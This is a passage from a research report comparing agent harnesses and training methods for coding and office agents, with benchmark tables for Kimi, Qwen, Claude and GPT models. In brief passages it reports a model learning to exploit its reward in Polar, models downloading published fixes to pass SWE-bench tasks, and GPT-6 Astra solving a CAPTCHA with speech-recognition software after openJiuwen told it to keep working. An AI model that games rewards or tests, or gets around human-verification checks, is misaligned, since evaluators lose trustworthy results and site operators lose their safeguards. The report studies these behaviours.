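| Moonshot's internal benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% | +16.7 points |

Most of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp comes from comparing it with a single agent that had no way to manage its context. When the single agent used a simple rule that discards the accumulated history, it scored 74.9%, 3.5 points below the swarm. The WideSearch baseline may have the same weakness. According to the notes to Kimi's K2.5 announcement, the single agent had no context management there either, and any run that outgrew the context window counted as a failure. Moonshot designed the internal benchmark's tasks to reward parallel work.

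The savings in time are larger. On WideSearch, the single agent took 3 to 4.5 times as long as the swarm to reach the same score, and the gap widened as the target score rose. *Kimi K2.5* presents this as execution time, while the announcement describes it as a reduction in critical steps that cuts running time by a similar amount.

Later Kimi models have higher scores, but these are weak evidence of how much the training for delegation contributed. Claw Times, a secondary source, reports a BrowseComp score of 86.3% for K2.6 in swarm mode and describes a larger swarm, with 300 agents and 4,000 steps. The swarm's size and the model both changed, so either could explain the gain. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, cites a score of 91.2% from Moonshot for K3, which was released in mid-2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Kimi, compared with about 1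 trillion for K2.5, and Moonshot trained it with contexts of up to a million tokens. A single agent with a window that large would also have less need for subagents to save space.

### Separating delegation from extra computation

Moonshot's experiment doesn't control for extra computation. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take 15 steps and each subagent 100. If ten subagents ran in parallel and each used all 100 steps, they would do 1,000 steps of work but count as only 101 critical steps, including the step that started them. Comparing agents by critical steps therefore shows which one makes the user wait longer, but not which one gets more from the same amount of computation.

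The published scores also don't separate the effect of training the orchestrator from the effect of the swarm software, because they compare a trained orchestrator with a single agent. Testing an untrained orchestrator with the same subagents would show how much the software does alone. The rise in accuracy during training doesn't settle this, since the model was also using more subagents, and therefore probably more computation. A better experiment would run the orchestrator before and after training, with and without subagents, and give all four versions the same total number of tokens.

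Sun and colleagues trained a version of their agent that could run branches in parallel. It read about 110 web pages per question, compared with about 80 for the version that ran one branch at a time, but scored slightly lower (61.3% versus 62.0%). Reading more pages did not help, at least on those questions. The researchers suggest that the questions required following one line of inquiry in depth, and that parallel branches might do better on broad searches like those in WideSearch.

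*Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), a physics study, reports that a swarm of agents outperformed isolated agents with the same brief, quota and tools. Extra computation could explain the difference if each agent had its own quota, but not if the quota covered the whole swarm. Adding agents did not reliably help. On one of the study's two physical models, swarms of 5, 18 and 48 agents reached best results of 16.29, 15.62 and 16.05. The study attributes the swarm's success partly to agents building on each other's findings. The agents did not have to learn this through training, so an outside operator could get the benefit from software alone.

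Moonshot has released K2.5's weights, so an outside operator can run the trained orchestrator without Moonshot's product. The operator still needs software that starts the subagents, gives them tools and returns their output in a form the model can use. Whoever runs that software also sets the number of subagents and the steps each may take.

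## Experiments that train a model inside one harness and test it in another

Most of the training experiments so far tested each model in the harness it had trained in. They show that a model can learn to write summaries or direct subagents, but not whether those skills carry over to another developer's harness. If the joint-training argument is right, part of the gain from training should disappear when the harness changes. In 2026, several groups trained small open-weight models inside working harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code, and some then tested the models in harnesses that had not been used in training.

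### How to train through an unmodified harness

Training software usually runs the agent loop itself, so it has a record of every token. But a product harness runs its own loop, and some harnesses are closed programs that outsiders can't edit. Researchers often worked around this problem by writing a simplified copy of the harness for training, but this meant the model was trained in different software from the harness it would later use.

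However a harness works inside, it has to call a model. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, take advantage of this. They change the address to which the harness sends its calls, so that the calls pass through a proxy, a relay program in front of the model they are training. A training run then goes like this:

1. The harness starts in an isolated container with a task, such as a bug to fix, and works as it would for a customer.
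2. For each call, the proxy detects whether the request is in Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google's format and translates it for the local model. It records the tokens in the prompt, the tokens the model produces and the probability of each.
3. The proxy translates the answer back into the format the harness expects. The harness runs tools, compacts the context and starts subagents by its own rules.
4. When the run ends, tests check the result in a fresh copy of the project and set the reward.
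5. Polar rebuilds the recorded calls into trajectories, and the training software uses them to adjust the weights.

The rebuilding matters because one bug can take hundreds of calls, and each prompt repeats most of the one before. Polar joins a call to an earlier one if its prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as the earlier prompt. The joined trajectory is

z = p₁ ‖ a₁ ‖ u₁ ‖ a₂ ‖ u₂ ‖ … ‖ a_K,

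where ‖ means "followed by", p₁ is the first prompt, each a is an answer from the model, and each u is text that the harness added afterwards, such as a tool result. Only the tokens in the answers count in training. Compaction or a new subagent breaks the match, so Polar starts another trajectory there.

Joining the calls cut the number of updates over three training steps from 1,185 to 218 and the time from about 190 minutes to 35. When Xu and colleagues instead treated each call as a separate example and gave it the final reward, the model learned to exploit the reward.

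*OpenForgeRL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar proxy and runs each harness in a remote container. It sets a time limit on each run rather than a turn limit, because Codex has no turn limit to set and other harnesses count turns differently. It discards any run that times out or crashes.

Training inside a product harness doesn't automatically teach the skills that lengthen runs. *ClawGym II* leaves out of training the calls in which the model writes a summary or works as a subagent, because the final reward is a poor measure of how well it did those jobs. The model therefore practises continuing from the harness's summaries but isn't rewarded for writing good ones. In the CompactionRL experiments, a version with the same restriction improved results on one benchmark but not the other.

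### Why the exact tokens matter

Harnesses exchange text with a model, but training works on tokens, and the same text can correspond to different tokens. Suppose a model writes "filename" as two tokens, "file" and "name". If the training software has only the text, it might encode the word as one token. It would then use the model's reward to adjust the probability of a token the model never chose.

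Harnesses make this more likely because they may change the spacing in a tool call or rearrange a message before including it in the next prompt. Polar and *ClawGym II* avoid the problem by training on the tokens in the proxy's record, while the harness works with text decoded from them. *LEGO-RL* (2026) also keeps the original tokens. It compares each new prompt with the record, message by message, and excludes any history it can't match reliably.

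Even with the right tokens, the probabilities can be slightly off, because the software that runs the model and the software that trains it do the arithmetic differently. *ClawGym II* corrects for this by multiplying each token's training signal by

w = min(π_train / π_run, c).

Here π_run is the token's probability when the model produced it, π_train is the probability the training software calculates for the same token, and c is a cap. If π_run is 0.50 and π_train is 0.45, the weight is 0.9. The cap stops a few tokens with extreme ratios from dominating the update.

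The training program can keep running despite these errors while the model learns from the wrong signal. *ClawGym II* warns that the mismatch can make training unstable.

### What training in a harness buys

Xu and colleagues trained four copies of Qwen3.5-4B, each in a different coding harness, on the same 293 tasks. They then tested each copy on SWE-bench Verified in the harness it had trained in:

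| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | +22.6 points |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | +4.8 points |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | +0.6 points |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | +6.2 points |

Before training, the same model solved 34.6% of the tasks in Qwen Code and 3.8% in Codex. It could evidently fix many of the bugs but couldn't use Codex's tools to do it. Much of the 22.6-point gain must therefore come from learning to operate Codex. Even the trained copy solved fewer tasks in Codex than the untrained model did in Qwen Code.

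Qwen Code comes from the developer of the Qwen models, so the small gain there (three tasks out of 500) might be because the model had already learned to use it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model did about as well in Pi, which is not a Qwen product. Pi has only a few tools, for running commands and for reading, editing and writing files, and a model may be able to use such a simple harness well without training in it.

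*ClawGym II* reports that training Qwen3-30B raised its score on a benchmark of general office and computer tasks by 9.98 points through OpenClaw and 14.81 through Claude Code. These gains don't show that Claude Code is the better harness for training, because the two runs started from different versions of the model. The Claude Code run started from the original model and raised its score from 37.06 to 51.87. The OpenClaw run started from a copy that had already been trained to imitate example runs. That training raised its score from 45.11 to 52.64, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.62, for a total gain of 17.51 points in OpenClaw.

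The 8-billion-parameter version shows the same pattern as Polar's results. It started at only 18.54 in Claude Code and gained 23.51 points, the study's largest improvement on this benchmark. Part of this gain again probably came from learning to use an unfamiliar harness rather than from greater ability.

### What survives a change of harness

*OpenForgeRL* directly tests what happens when a trained model is used in a different harness, which none of these scores measure. Yu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-30B in ZeroClaw, a lightweight version of OpenClaw, and another copy in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex, using the same tasks and training recipe for both. The table gives success rates on ClawEval, a set of everyday jobs such as reading email and updating support tickets.

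| Harnesses used in training | Tested in ZeroClaw | Tested in OpenClaw | Tested in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0% | 14.7% | 16.8% |
| All three | 48.5% | 20.9% | 32.5% |

Training in ZeroClaw alone added 13.5 points there, 3.3 in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex. In the notation S(m, h) from earlier, with m₀ and m₁ for the model before and after training, the share of the gain that carries over from the training harness h to another harness h′ is

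[S(m₁, h′) − S(m₀, h′)] / [S(m₁, h) − S(m₀, h)].

The share of the gain that carried over was 24% for OpenClaw and 34% for Codex. These shares depend on the scale, because the model started much lower in the two unfamiliar harnesses. In log-odds, about half of the gain carried over to OpenClaw and about two-thirds to Codex. On either scale, some of what the model learned was useful in other harnesses, and some helped mainly in ZeroClaw.

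Training in all three harnesses raised the score in Codex by 20.3 points, so practice in Codex itself made a large difference. OpenClaw and Codex also put the model at a disadvantage unrelated to training, because it had to learn about the benchmark's special tools from instruction files. ZeroClaw lets researchers add those tools directly.

Yu and colleagues also examined how reinforcement learning changed the behaviour of the model trained across several harnesses. In ZeroClaw, general shell commands fell from 22.6% to 13.9% of its tool calls, and it used the dedicated tools more, a habit that helps only where such tools exist. In Codex, it more often reread what it had written to check it, which would be useful in almost any harness. It also got better at recovering from failed commands, but this remained its weakest skill.

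*The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim et al., 2026) likewise found that agents trained in a minimal harness did worse when their tools changed. An agent that has practised with only a few fixed tools may have had little reason to learn to use new ones from their descriptions.

### When the model and the harness develop together

Other experiments change the harness and the weights in turn. In *CoTrace* (2026), AI models first propose improvements to the harness with the weights fixed, and training then updates the weights with the harness fixed. *CoTrace* keeps a change of either kind only if the agent newly solves more tasks than it newly fails, on 102 terminal tasks kept out of training.

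With Qwen3.5-9B as the starting model, the supervised version of the method raised the number of solved tasks from 78 to 88. Four of the ten extra tasks came from changes to the harness and six from changes to the weights. A version with reinforcement learning solved 90, and five of its twelve extra tasks came from the harness and seven from the weights.

*CoTrace* also reports the four scores needed to measure an interaction, for the supervised version's first model update and the harness change that followed it:

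| Tasks solved out of 102 | Original weights | Updated weights |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier harness | 78 | 82 |
| New harness | 82 | 86 |

With the new weights, the model solved four more tasks in either version of the harness, so the measured interaction between weights and harness is zero. But the new harness only revised the earlier one, a much smaller change than moving from Claude Code to Codex. Repeated runs also varied by about two tasks, enough to hide a modest interaction.

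The gains seemed to disappear when the researchers tested the trained weights on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in a baseline harness. The supervised model solved an average of 18.3 of the 89 tasks, compared with 18.7 for the original model. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved about one more than the original. *CoTrace* treats this as evidence that much of the gain depends on the pairing of model and harness, but the tasks had changed too, so the weights might have learned something specific to the training tasks. The weights also accounted for only six or seven of the extra tasks in the headline gains, so there was less improvement to carry over.

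A test on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug fixes, separates the two causes better. Each row in the table compares the same weights on the same tasks in two harnesses, the minimal third-party mini-swe-agent and the harness that *CoTrace* had adopted for that model.

| Weights | mini-swe-agent | Adopted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.7% | 37.3% |
| Supervised training | 24.7% | 35.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 41.0% |

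Supervised training made the model score 10 points lower than the original in the unfamiliar harness. The model ended 155 of its 300 runs there without submitting a fix, compared with 64 in its adopted harness. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than the original in both harnesses, though its lead in mini-swe-agent was only six tasks.

This suggests that whether a model's skills transfer to another harness depends on the training method as well as the harness it trained in. The supervised model learned to imitate successful runs, which contain many details specific to one harness, while the other model learned from its own attempts and their outcomes. The comparison is suggestive at most, because it covers only one model and one series of updates for each method.

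*Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes another way imitation can fail. The Salesforce researchers first improved a harness around Qwen3-Coder-30B without changing the model's weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed edits in response to failures, and the system kept those that raised the score on validation tasks. The average success rate on seven kinds of business task rose from 29.2% to 78.0%.

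When the researchers trained Qwen on a mix of its own successful runs and Gemini's, Qwen's score in the improved harness fell from 78.0% to 63.1%, with losses on all seven kinds of task, even though Gemini itself scored 93.6% in that harness. The same recipe in the plain harness raised Qwen's score from 29.2% to 35.5%.

After training, Qwen applied the harness's instructions for multi-step calculations in 76.1% of runs, up from 30.8%, so it had not forgotten how to use the harness. But its planning got worse, with planning faults rising from 1.1% to 14.6% of its serious failures. In one payroll audit, the trained model worked out the right answer but kept checking it and never submitted it. The researchers think that Qwen had copied Gemini's way of planning without the skill to carry it out, and that it no longer suited a harness they had built around its old habits.

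They avoided the damage by having Qwen do the task itself and Gemini rewrite only the step where Qwen went wrong. This raised the average to 79.7%, 1.7 points above the untrained model in the same harness. Almost all of the improvement since the start of the project came from the harness.

The same loss of fit could explain why improving a harness sometimes makes a newer version of the same model perform worse.

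### Training across several harnesses

The obvious remedy for a model that depends on one harness is to train it in several. In the OpenForgeRL experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a model in three harnesses, which raised its scores in all three. It did slightly better in ZeroClaw than a model trained only in ZeroClaw. The experiment doesn't show how the model would do in a harness it hadn't trained in.

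The published comparison in *ClawGym II* also covers only the harnesses its mixed model was trained in. The mixed training ran each task in both OpenClaw and Claude Code and updated one set of weights from the results. The resulting model matched or slightly beat the models trained in one harness, with no clear loss in either, which is useful for a developer that wants one model to serve two products.

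Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained Qwen3-8B on recorded runs from four coding harnesses, then tested it in those four and in a minimal loop not used in training. They also compared two ways of assigning credit, one that compares attempts only within the same harness and one that pools attempts across harnesses. The difference matters when every attempt at a task succeeds in harness A and fails in harness B. Within each harness, no attempt is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the task. If the attempts are pooled, those in A get positive credit and those in B get negative credit. The model can then learn from the task, but part of what it learns may be how to behave in A.

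Choosing between separate comparisons and pooling made little difference. Compared with the supervised model they started from, the average gain in the four training harnesses was 0.48 points with separate comparisons and 0.77 with pooling. In the new harness, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant. The harness mattered far more. Averaged over all versions of the model, the success rate ranged from 2.14% in Aider to 9.27% in OpenHands.

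This experiment is too weak to prove that training across harnesses doesn't carry over, because the model had improved so little in the harnesses it trained in that there was hardly any gain to transfer. Le and colleagues also didn't train a version in a single harness for comparison, so they can't say whether the variety helped. And they trained only on a fixed set of old runs, apart from one test in which they refreshed the set once, whereas the systems with larger gains kept collecting new runs as the model improved.

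Training a model in a mixture of harnesses can lower its scores. In *Harness-S*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in a single harness and another in a mixture of that harness and Claude Code, then tested both in the original harness. The mixture lowered the average score from 49.0% to 46.7% on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated applications, and from 64.0% to 62.8% on a database benchmark. It raised the score on bug fixing from 22.5% to 23.3%. A model with limited training may lose more from dividing that training between harnesses than it gains from the variety.

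*Harness-S* therefore uses other harnesses only for tasks the model fails in the original one. Before training, an AI model edits the original harness into many variants, each meant to fix a particular kind of failure. During training, the model attempts each task several times in the original harness. If every attempt fails, the model has no success to learn from, so the system picks variants that seem suited to the task, and the same model tries again in those. The model then learns from any successes. The aim is a model that can do these tasks in the original harness alone.

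Zhang and colleagues report that this beat ordinary training when they tested the model in the original harness, and that the improvements persisted in harnesses it hadn't been trained in. Some of the benefit probably comes from the second round of attempts, because just retrying failed tasks in the original harness raised the 4-billion-parameter model's AppWorld score from 49.0% to 51.9%.

They also tracked how useful fixed variants were as the model trained. A variant that beat the original harness early in training could do worse than the original later. Absorption would look like this, because once the model has learned to avoid a failure, the code that used to repair it may just get in the way.

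Moonshot, which makes very large models, varied the harness configuration while training Kimi K3, according to Le and colleagues.

### Moving a harness's behaviour into the weights

Harness distillation tries to make part of the harness unnecessary. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a minimal harness whose only tool runs shell commands. It then evolves a specialised harness for each of three fields (spreadsheets, simulated applications and chemistry), with extra tools, rules, instructions and stored experience. The goal is a model that behaves in the minimal harness as it would in the specialised one.

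Recordings from the specialised harness won't do as training examples, because they contain calls to tools that the minimal harness lacks. Harness-Zero gets round this with a second agent that reviews the model's work:

1. The model works in the minimal harness and proposes its next action.
2. Before anything happens, the reviewing agent checks the proposal against guidance adapted from the specialised harness. A rule that used to block a risky action, for example, becomes a warning to the reviewer.
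3. The reviewer lets a sound proposal through unchanged. Otherwise it makes the smallest correction it can, using only actions available in the minimal harness.
4. The harness carries out the accepted action, and the model continues from the result. It never gets to read the review.
5. Training on these corrected runs teaches the model to take the accepted actions by itself.

The reviewer can't look up solutions or see anything hidden from the model. If the model gives its final answer too early, the reviewer can replace that answer with code that checks the work, and the result of the check becomes part of the run.

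Qwen3.5-9B averaged 23.3% across the three fields in the minimal harness before training, and 41.7% with the specialised harnesses attached. After training, it scored 44.3% in the minimal harness with no reviewer. It also used 27% to 86% fewer tokens per task, depending on the field.

This is the most direct evidence in these experiments for the weights claim, since the gain remained after the researchers removed the specialised code. Ordinary teaching by a stronger model doesn't seem to explain the gain. In one controlled comparison, training on the reviewed runs led to a score of 30%. The alternatives, which included copying a stronger model's runs directly and using a reviewer without the specialised guidance, scored between 3% and 15%.

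The result covers only the kinds of tasks used in training, and the minimal harness still ran the loop, executed commands and returned the results. The specialised harness blocked risky actions, but distillation only teaches the model to avoid them, so the enforcement argument still applies.

*Self-Harness* (June 2026) instead keeps the model's weights fixed and has the model rewrite its own harness. Whatever the model learns ends up in code and instructions that people can read, edit and delete. The Salesforce experiment achieved sizable gains without changing the weights, though there a stronger model wrote the harness changes. Such changes can also help other models, as when Gemini's score rose from 84.4% in the plain harness to 93.6% in the one evolved for Qwen.

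Unlike Harness-Zero's method, this one needs no access to the model's weights, so an outside operator can use it with a closed model such as Claude or GPT.

### How far small open models bear on frontier ones

The models in these experiments have 4 billion to 30 billion parameters, and most were trained on a few hundred to a few thousand tasks. Developers of closed frontier models don't publish comparable tests, so any conclusion about Claude or GPT has to be drawn by analogy.

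The analogy best supports the claim that a model can have a native advantage in the harness it was trained in. With the tasks and starting model held fixed, training in one harness improved performance mainly in that harness. Larger models learn from rewards in the same way, so there is no obvious reason why this wouldn't happen to them too.

These studies are a poor guide to how much a frontier model gains from training in its developer's own harness. Qwen3.5-4B had a lot to gain in Codex because it could barely use Codex before training. A frontier model can probably work out unfamiliar tools from their descriptions, so it would have less to learn in any one harness and would lose less when moved to another. But a frontier developer can also train for far longer inside its own product, which might fit the model to that product more closely than the training in these studies did.

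The variety of harnesses used in training also matters, and outsiders don't know what it was for GPT or Claude. If OpenAI trained a model only in Codex, the model trained only in ZeroClaw would be the closer comparison. If OpenAI trained it in many harnesses, as Moonshot did in some form for Kimi K3, the advantage of running it in Codex could be small.

Despite the success of distillation, a specialised harness can still give a frontier model something it has not already absorbed. When Ye and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol their specialised chemistry harness, its score rose from 50% to 66%. On the simulated applications, where it already scored 96.4%, the harness lowered its score slightly.

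A developer could settle much of this by training two copies of the same starting model, one in its own product and the other across many harnesses. It would then test both copies on short and long tasks, in the product and in a harness that neither was trained in. The long tasks matter because, if the joint-training argument is right, the native advantage grows with task length, and the whole-benchmark scores in these experiments don't show whether it does. Outsiders can't run this experiment on a closed model because they can only change the harness around the finished model.

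## Experiments that keep the model and change the harness

Outsiders can't retrain Claude or GPT, but they can run either model in several harnesses on the same tasks. This shows whether the model performs better in its developer's harness than in others, though it doesn't show whether joint training is the reason.

### Time horizons in Claude Code and Codex

METR ran the most direct test, comparing time horizons across harnesses in a February 2026 note. It usually evaluates models in two general-purpose harnesses, a plain ReAct loop and Triframe. Triframe calls the model many times for every action. One call suggests a strategy, several propose actions, and several more compare and rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated proposal.

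METR had already measured Opus 4.5 in its ReAct harness and GPT-5 in its Triframe harness. A METR researcher then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. Preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so each first-party harness was compared with the METR harness that seemed to suit the model better.

The researcher made small changes to Claude Code and Codex, such as messages telling the agent how many tokens it had left. Where either did much worse than METR's harness, the researcher checked the transcripts for technical faults, and rescored some correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because of a stray space or line break.

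Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than ReAct did in 50.7% of bootstrap samples. Codex gave GPT-5 a longer time horizon than Triframe did in 14.5%. Each bootstrap sample is a random draw from the original tasks with repeats allowed, so some tasks may appear more than once and others not at all. Recalculating the time horizons for many samples shows how much the comparison depends on which tasks were in the original set.

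A figure of 50.7% means that each harness came out ahead in about half the samples. Codex came out behind in about six samples out of seven, which leans towards Triframe but isn't statistically significant. Neither percentage is a success rate or a measure of how big the difference was. A result near 50% can also occur when there is a real gap but the data are too noisy to reveal it.

One concern was that Claude Code and Codex might need more tokens than METR's harnesses. Opus 4.5 initially had a budget of 8 million tokens in every harness, and GPT-5 had 16 million. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the end of its budget, so the researcher repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens. The preliminary time horizon barely changed.

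Other limitations remain. METR's versions of Claude Code and Codex were "still rough around the edges", and prompts that discouraged the agents from giving up early might have helped. People also mostly use these products interactively, while METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a report offering the user more help, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of a four-step plan, realised that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway.

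GPT-5 was also not the model that OpenAI had specialised for Codex. The researcher thought GPT-5-Codex might do much better in Codex, but doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. A model could therefore still gain substantially from running in its native harness. METR had also tried Codex while evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI trained for compaction, and saw no major improvement over its own harnesses in what it describes as initial experiments.

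### Newer models in native and outside harnesses

METR's comparison covers models from 2025. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published results for 66 configurations that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They ran five models in each of four harnesses (OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, Pi and openJiuwen) on three benchmarks. They also ran Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. All four shared harnesses are outside harnesses for Claude and GPT, but DeepSeek Harness is first-party for the DeepSeek model.

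The largest reversal came on Terminal-Bench 4, where they used 63 difficult command-line tasks:

| Model | OpenHands | Pi | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.14% | 30.16% | −26.98 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.21% | 60.32% | +11.11 points |

The interaction is 11.11 − (−26.98) = 38.09 points. Claude led GPT by five tasks in OpenHands and trailed it by 19 in Pi, so the order of the two models on a single-harness leaderboard would have depended on which of these harnesses it used.

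If the four scores were independent, the standard error of this interaction would be about 12 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, and four harnesses and five models allow 60 such comparisons on each benchmark, so the most striking one probably overstates the true effect. Neither OpenHands nor Pi comes from Anthropic or OpenAI, so the interaction is not a native advantage. A model can work much better in some harnesses than in others even when no developer has shipped the pair as a product.

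The next table compares each model's results in its native harness with its results in the four outside harnesses. Scores are percentages of the maximum, and two of the benchmarks give partial credit. TUA-Bench covers general work in a terminal, and ALE-CLI covers professional workflows.

| Native pairing | Benchmark | Native score | Best outside score | Average outside score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
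| Opus 5 in Claude Code | TUA-Bench | 68.9 | 65.4 | 61.9 |
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | ALE-CLI | 54.3 | 53.1 | 49.5 |
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | Terminal-Bench 4 | 49.2 | 57.1 | 40.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | TUA-Bench | 63.7 | 66.4 | 64.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | ALE-CLI | 56.3 | 58.5 | 54.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Terminal-Bench 4 | 55.6 | 60.3 | 54.0 |

Claude Code was Claude's best harness on two of the three benchmarks, while Codex was never GPT's best. Beating the best of four outside scores is hard, because the highest score is often partly luck. Claude Code scored 5 to 8 points above the outside average on every benchmark, and Codex ranged from 1 point below it to 2 points above. An operator who picked an outside harness at random would probably have scored lower with Claude but lost very little with GPT. An operator who tested several could have matched or beaten the native harness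 in most cases.

The study doesn't include Claude in Codex or GPT in Claude Code, so it lacks two of the four scores needed to test for joint training.

Arjmandi tested fewer pairings, but ran each one twice on every task and took the 80 tasks from private codebases and recent programming contests. Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's Agent SDK and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex SDK, and both also ran in deepagents, a neutral harness that works with many developers' models.

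Opus 4.8's success rate was 1.25 points lower with the native harness (95% confidence interval −10.0 to +7.5), and GPT-5.5's was 1.25 points higher (−4.4 to +6.9). Both intervals include zero, but they also include differences of several points in either direction, so the study doesn't prove that the harnesses are equally good.

Opus 4.8's average combines opposite results on two types of task. The native harness was 9.0 points behind on the 61 repository tasks and 23.7 points ahead on the 19 contest tasks. When Arjmandi randomly shuffled the task-type labels, a contrast this large appeared in about 0.3% of shuffles. But Arjmandi chose the split after seeing the results and could have divided the tasks in other ways. GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern, since it solved every contest task in both harnesses.

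The choice of tasks also limits how far the result generalizes. In an initial pass over 256 tasks, the two native pairings had different outcomes on 24, and Arjmandi included all 24 in the final 80. Those tasks make up 30% of the final set, compared with 9% of the original one, so the averages don't reflect performance on an ordinary mix of work.

The solve rates were about equal, but the harnesses differed more in whether the agent finished on time. Arjmandi stopped every run at 20 minutes and graded whatever code was there. Opus 4.8 reached the limit in 32 of 160 runs in the neutral harness and in one run in the native harness. In 11 of those 32 runs, the code already passed the tests. An operator who needs an agent to finish unaided and on time might therefore prefer the native harness.

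### Comparing a harness swap with a rerun

An agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time with the same model and harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. They repeated many of the runs unchanged to measure this variation, and compared the differences between harnesses against it. They cut off internet access after finding that DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix in 71% of their early runs.

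On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of them, the same share as rerunning the same setup. Changing the model changed 26%. No harness led consistently across the seven models.

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of these tasks in three Claude Code runs, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On a larger set of easier tasks, it scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in each of the other harnesses, with 90% intervals of roughly 0 to 4 points. It solved over 93% of the easier tasks in every harness, which left little room for differences between them.

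Liu and Han also ran Opus 5 in a release of Claude Code from a year earlier, and it scored within one task of its result in the current release. A year of work on the product apparently added little on these tasks. However, the test was small, and they calculate that with 45 tasks it would miss even a 13-point difference about half the time.

Harnesses differed more in cost than in success. For one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) compared three open-source harnesses and found that the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, while success rates differed by 0 to 8 points. On a long run with a fixed budget, an agent will have to stop sooner if its harness uses more tokens.

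### Rules for continuing and stopping

Some harness effects were larger than the noise, and several came from simple rules about when a run continues. Qwen3.8-27B's solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. A likely reason is the cap on the length of a single model response. When a response hit the cap, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended this way, and 33 of them failed. With a higher cap, successes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, although this difference could be due to chance.

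Li and colleagues found similar effects. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs after a response hit its cap, and 48 of these went on to earn some credit, whereas Pi ended such runs. Pi's command tool also had no default time limit, so in 34 runs a command that never finished left the agent waiting until the deadline. GPT-6 Astra often avoided this problem by setting its own time limits, which it did for more than half of its commands in Pi. This may help explain why Pi suited GPT so well.

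Here the model and harness can partly substitute for each other, as the weights claim suggests. A model that sets its own time limits relies less on the harness. But any operator could add a default time limit to Pi in a few minutes, without access to the model's weights or its developer.

Continuing a run isn't always desirable. In one task, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated programs, and asked the user to complete it. Pi and DeepSeek Harness ended the run there. openJiuwen sent a standard message telling the model to keep working, and the model then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA and completed the task. The harness lengthened the run and raised the score by overriding the model's decision to leave the CAPTCHA to a person.

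### Results that favour a first-party harness

Gundlach and colleagues report the strongest result for Claude Code in their analysis of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on several agent benchmarks. The exceptional Claude Code scores mentioned earlier came from CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce the results of published research using the papers' code.

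The other two harnesses on that benchmark were one designed for it and the leaderboard's general-purpose agent, which can act only by writing Python. The result covers only Claude models, so it can't rule out the possibility that Claude Code had better tools.

Their wider analysis also found larger harness effects than Liu and Han did. They began with a regression that predicted success from the benchmark and the price of a run. Adding the harness improved the fit more than adding the model did. In the strongest cases, a specialist harness reached the same accuracy for about one-hundredth of the cost. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the leaderboard compares a basic general-purpose agent with software built for particular benchmarks, while Liu and Han compared three harnesses that programmers already use for the same kind of work. Harnesses should differ less when their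 developers have copied one another's best ideas.

*PatentAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on professional patent work. It runs models from several developers in Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and Hermes, a crossed comparison that the CORE-Bench result lacks. Averaged over the same six models, Claude Code scored 30.3, Codex 25.4, and the other two about 24 to 25. GPT-5.6 Sol got its highest score in Claude Code, narrowly above its score in OpenClaw, while Claude Opus did best in Hermes.

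On these tasks, Claude Code was a good harness for most models but had no special fit with Claude. This supports a version of the product claim that credits Anthropic's engineering rather than joint training. It also gives outside operators a reason to run other companies' models in Claude Code.

In *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital work, Codex had a large native advantage with one model but not with a newer one. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.47% of tasks in Codex, 22.08% in Goose, 20.78% in Pi and 12.99% in Qwen Code. At medium effort, the newer GPT-6 Sol passed 28.57% in Codex and 32.47% in Qwen Code. The percentages fit a set of 77 tasks, so Luna passed 15 more tasks in Codex than in Qwen Code, while Sol passed three fewer, a difference that could easily be chance.

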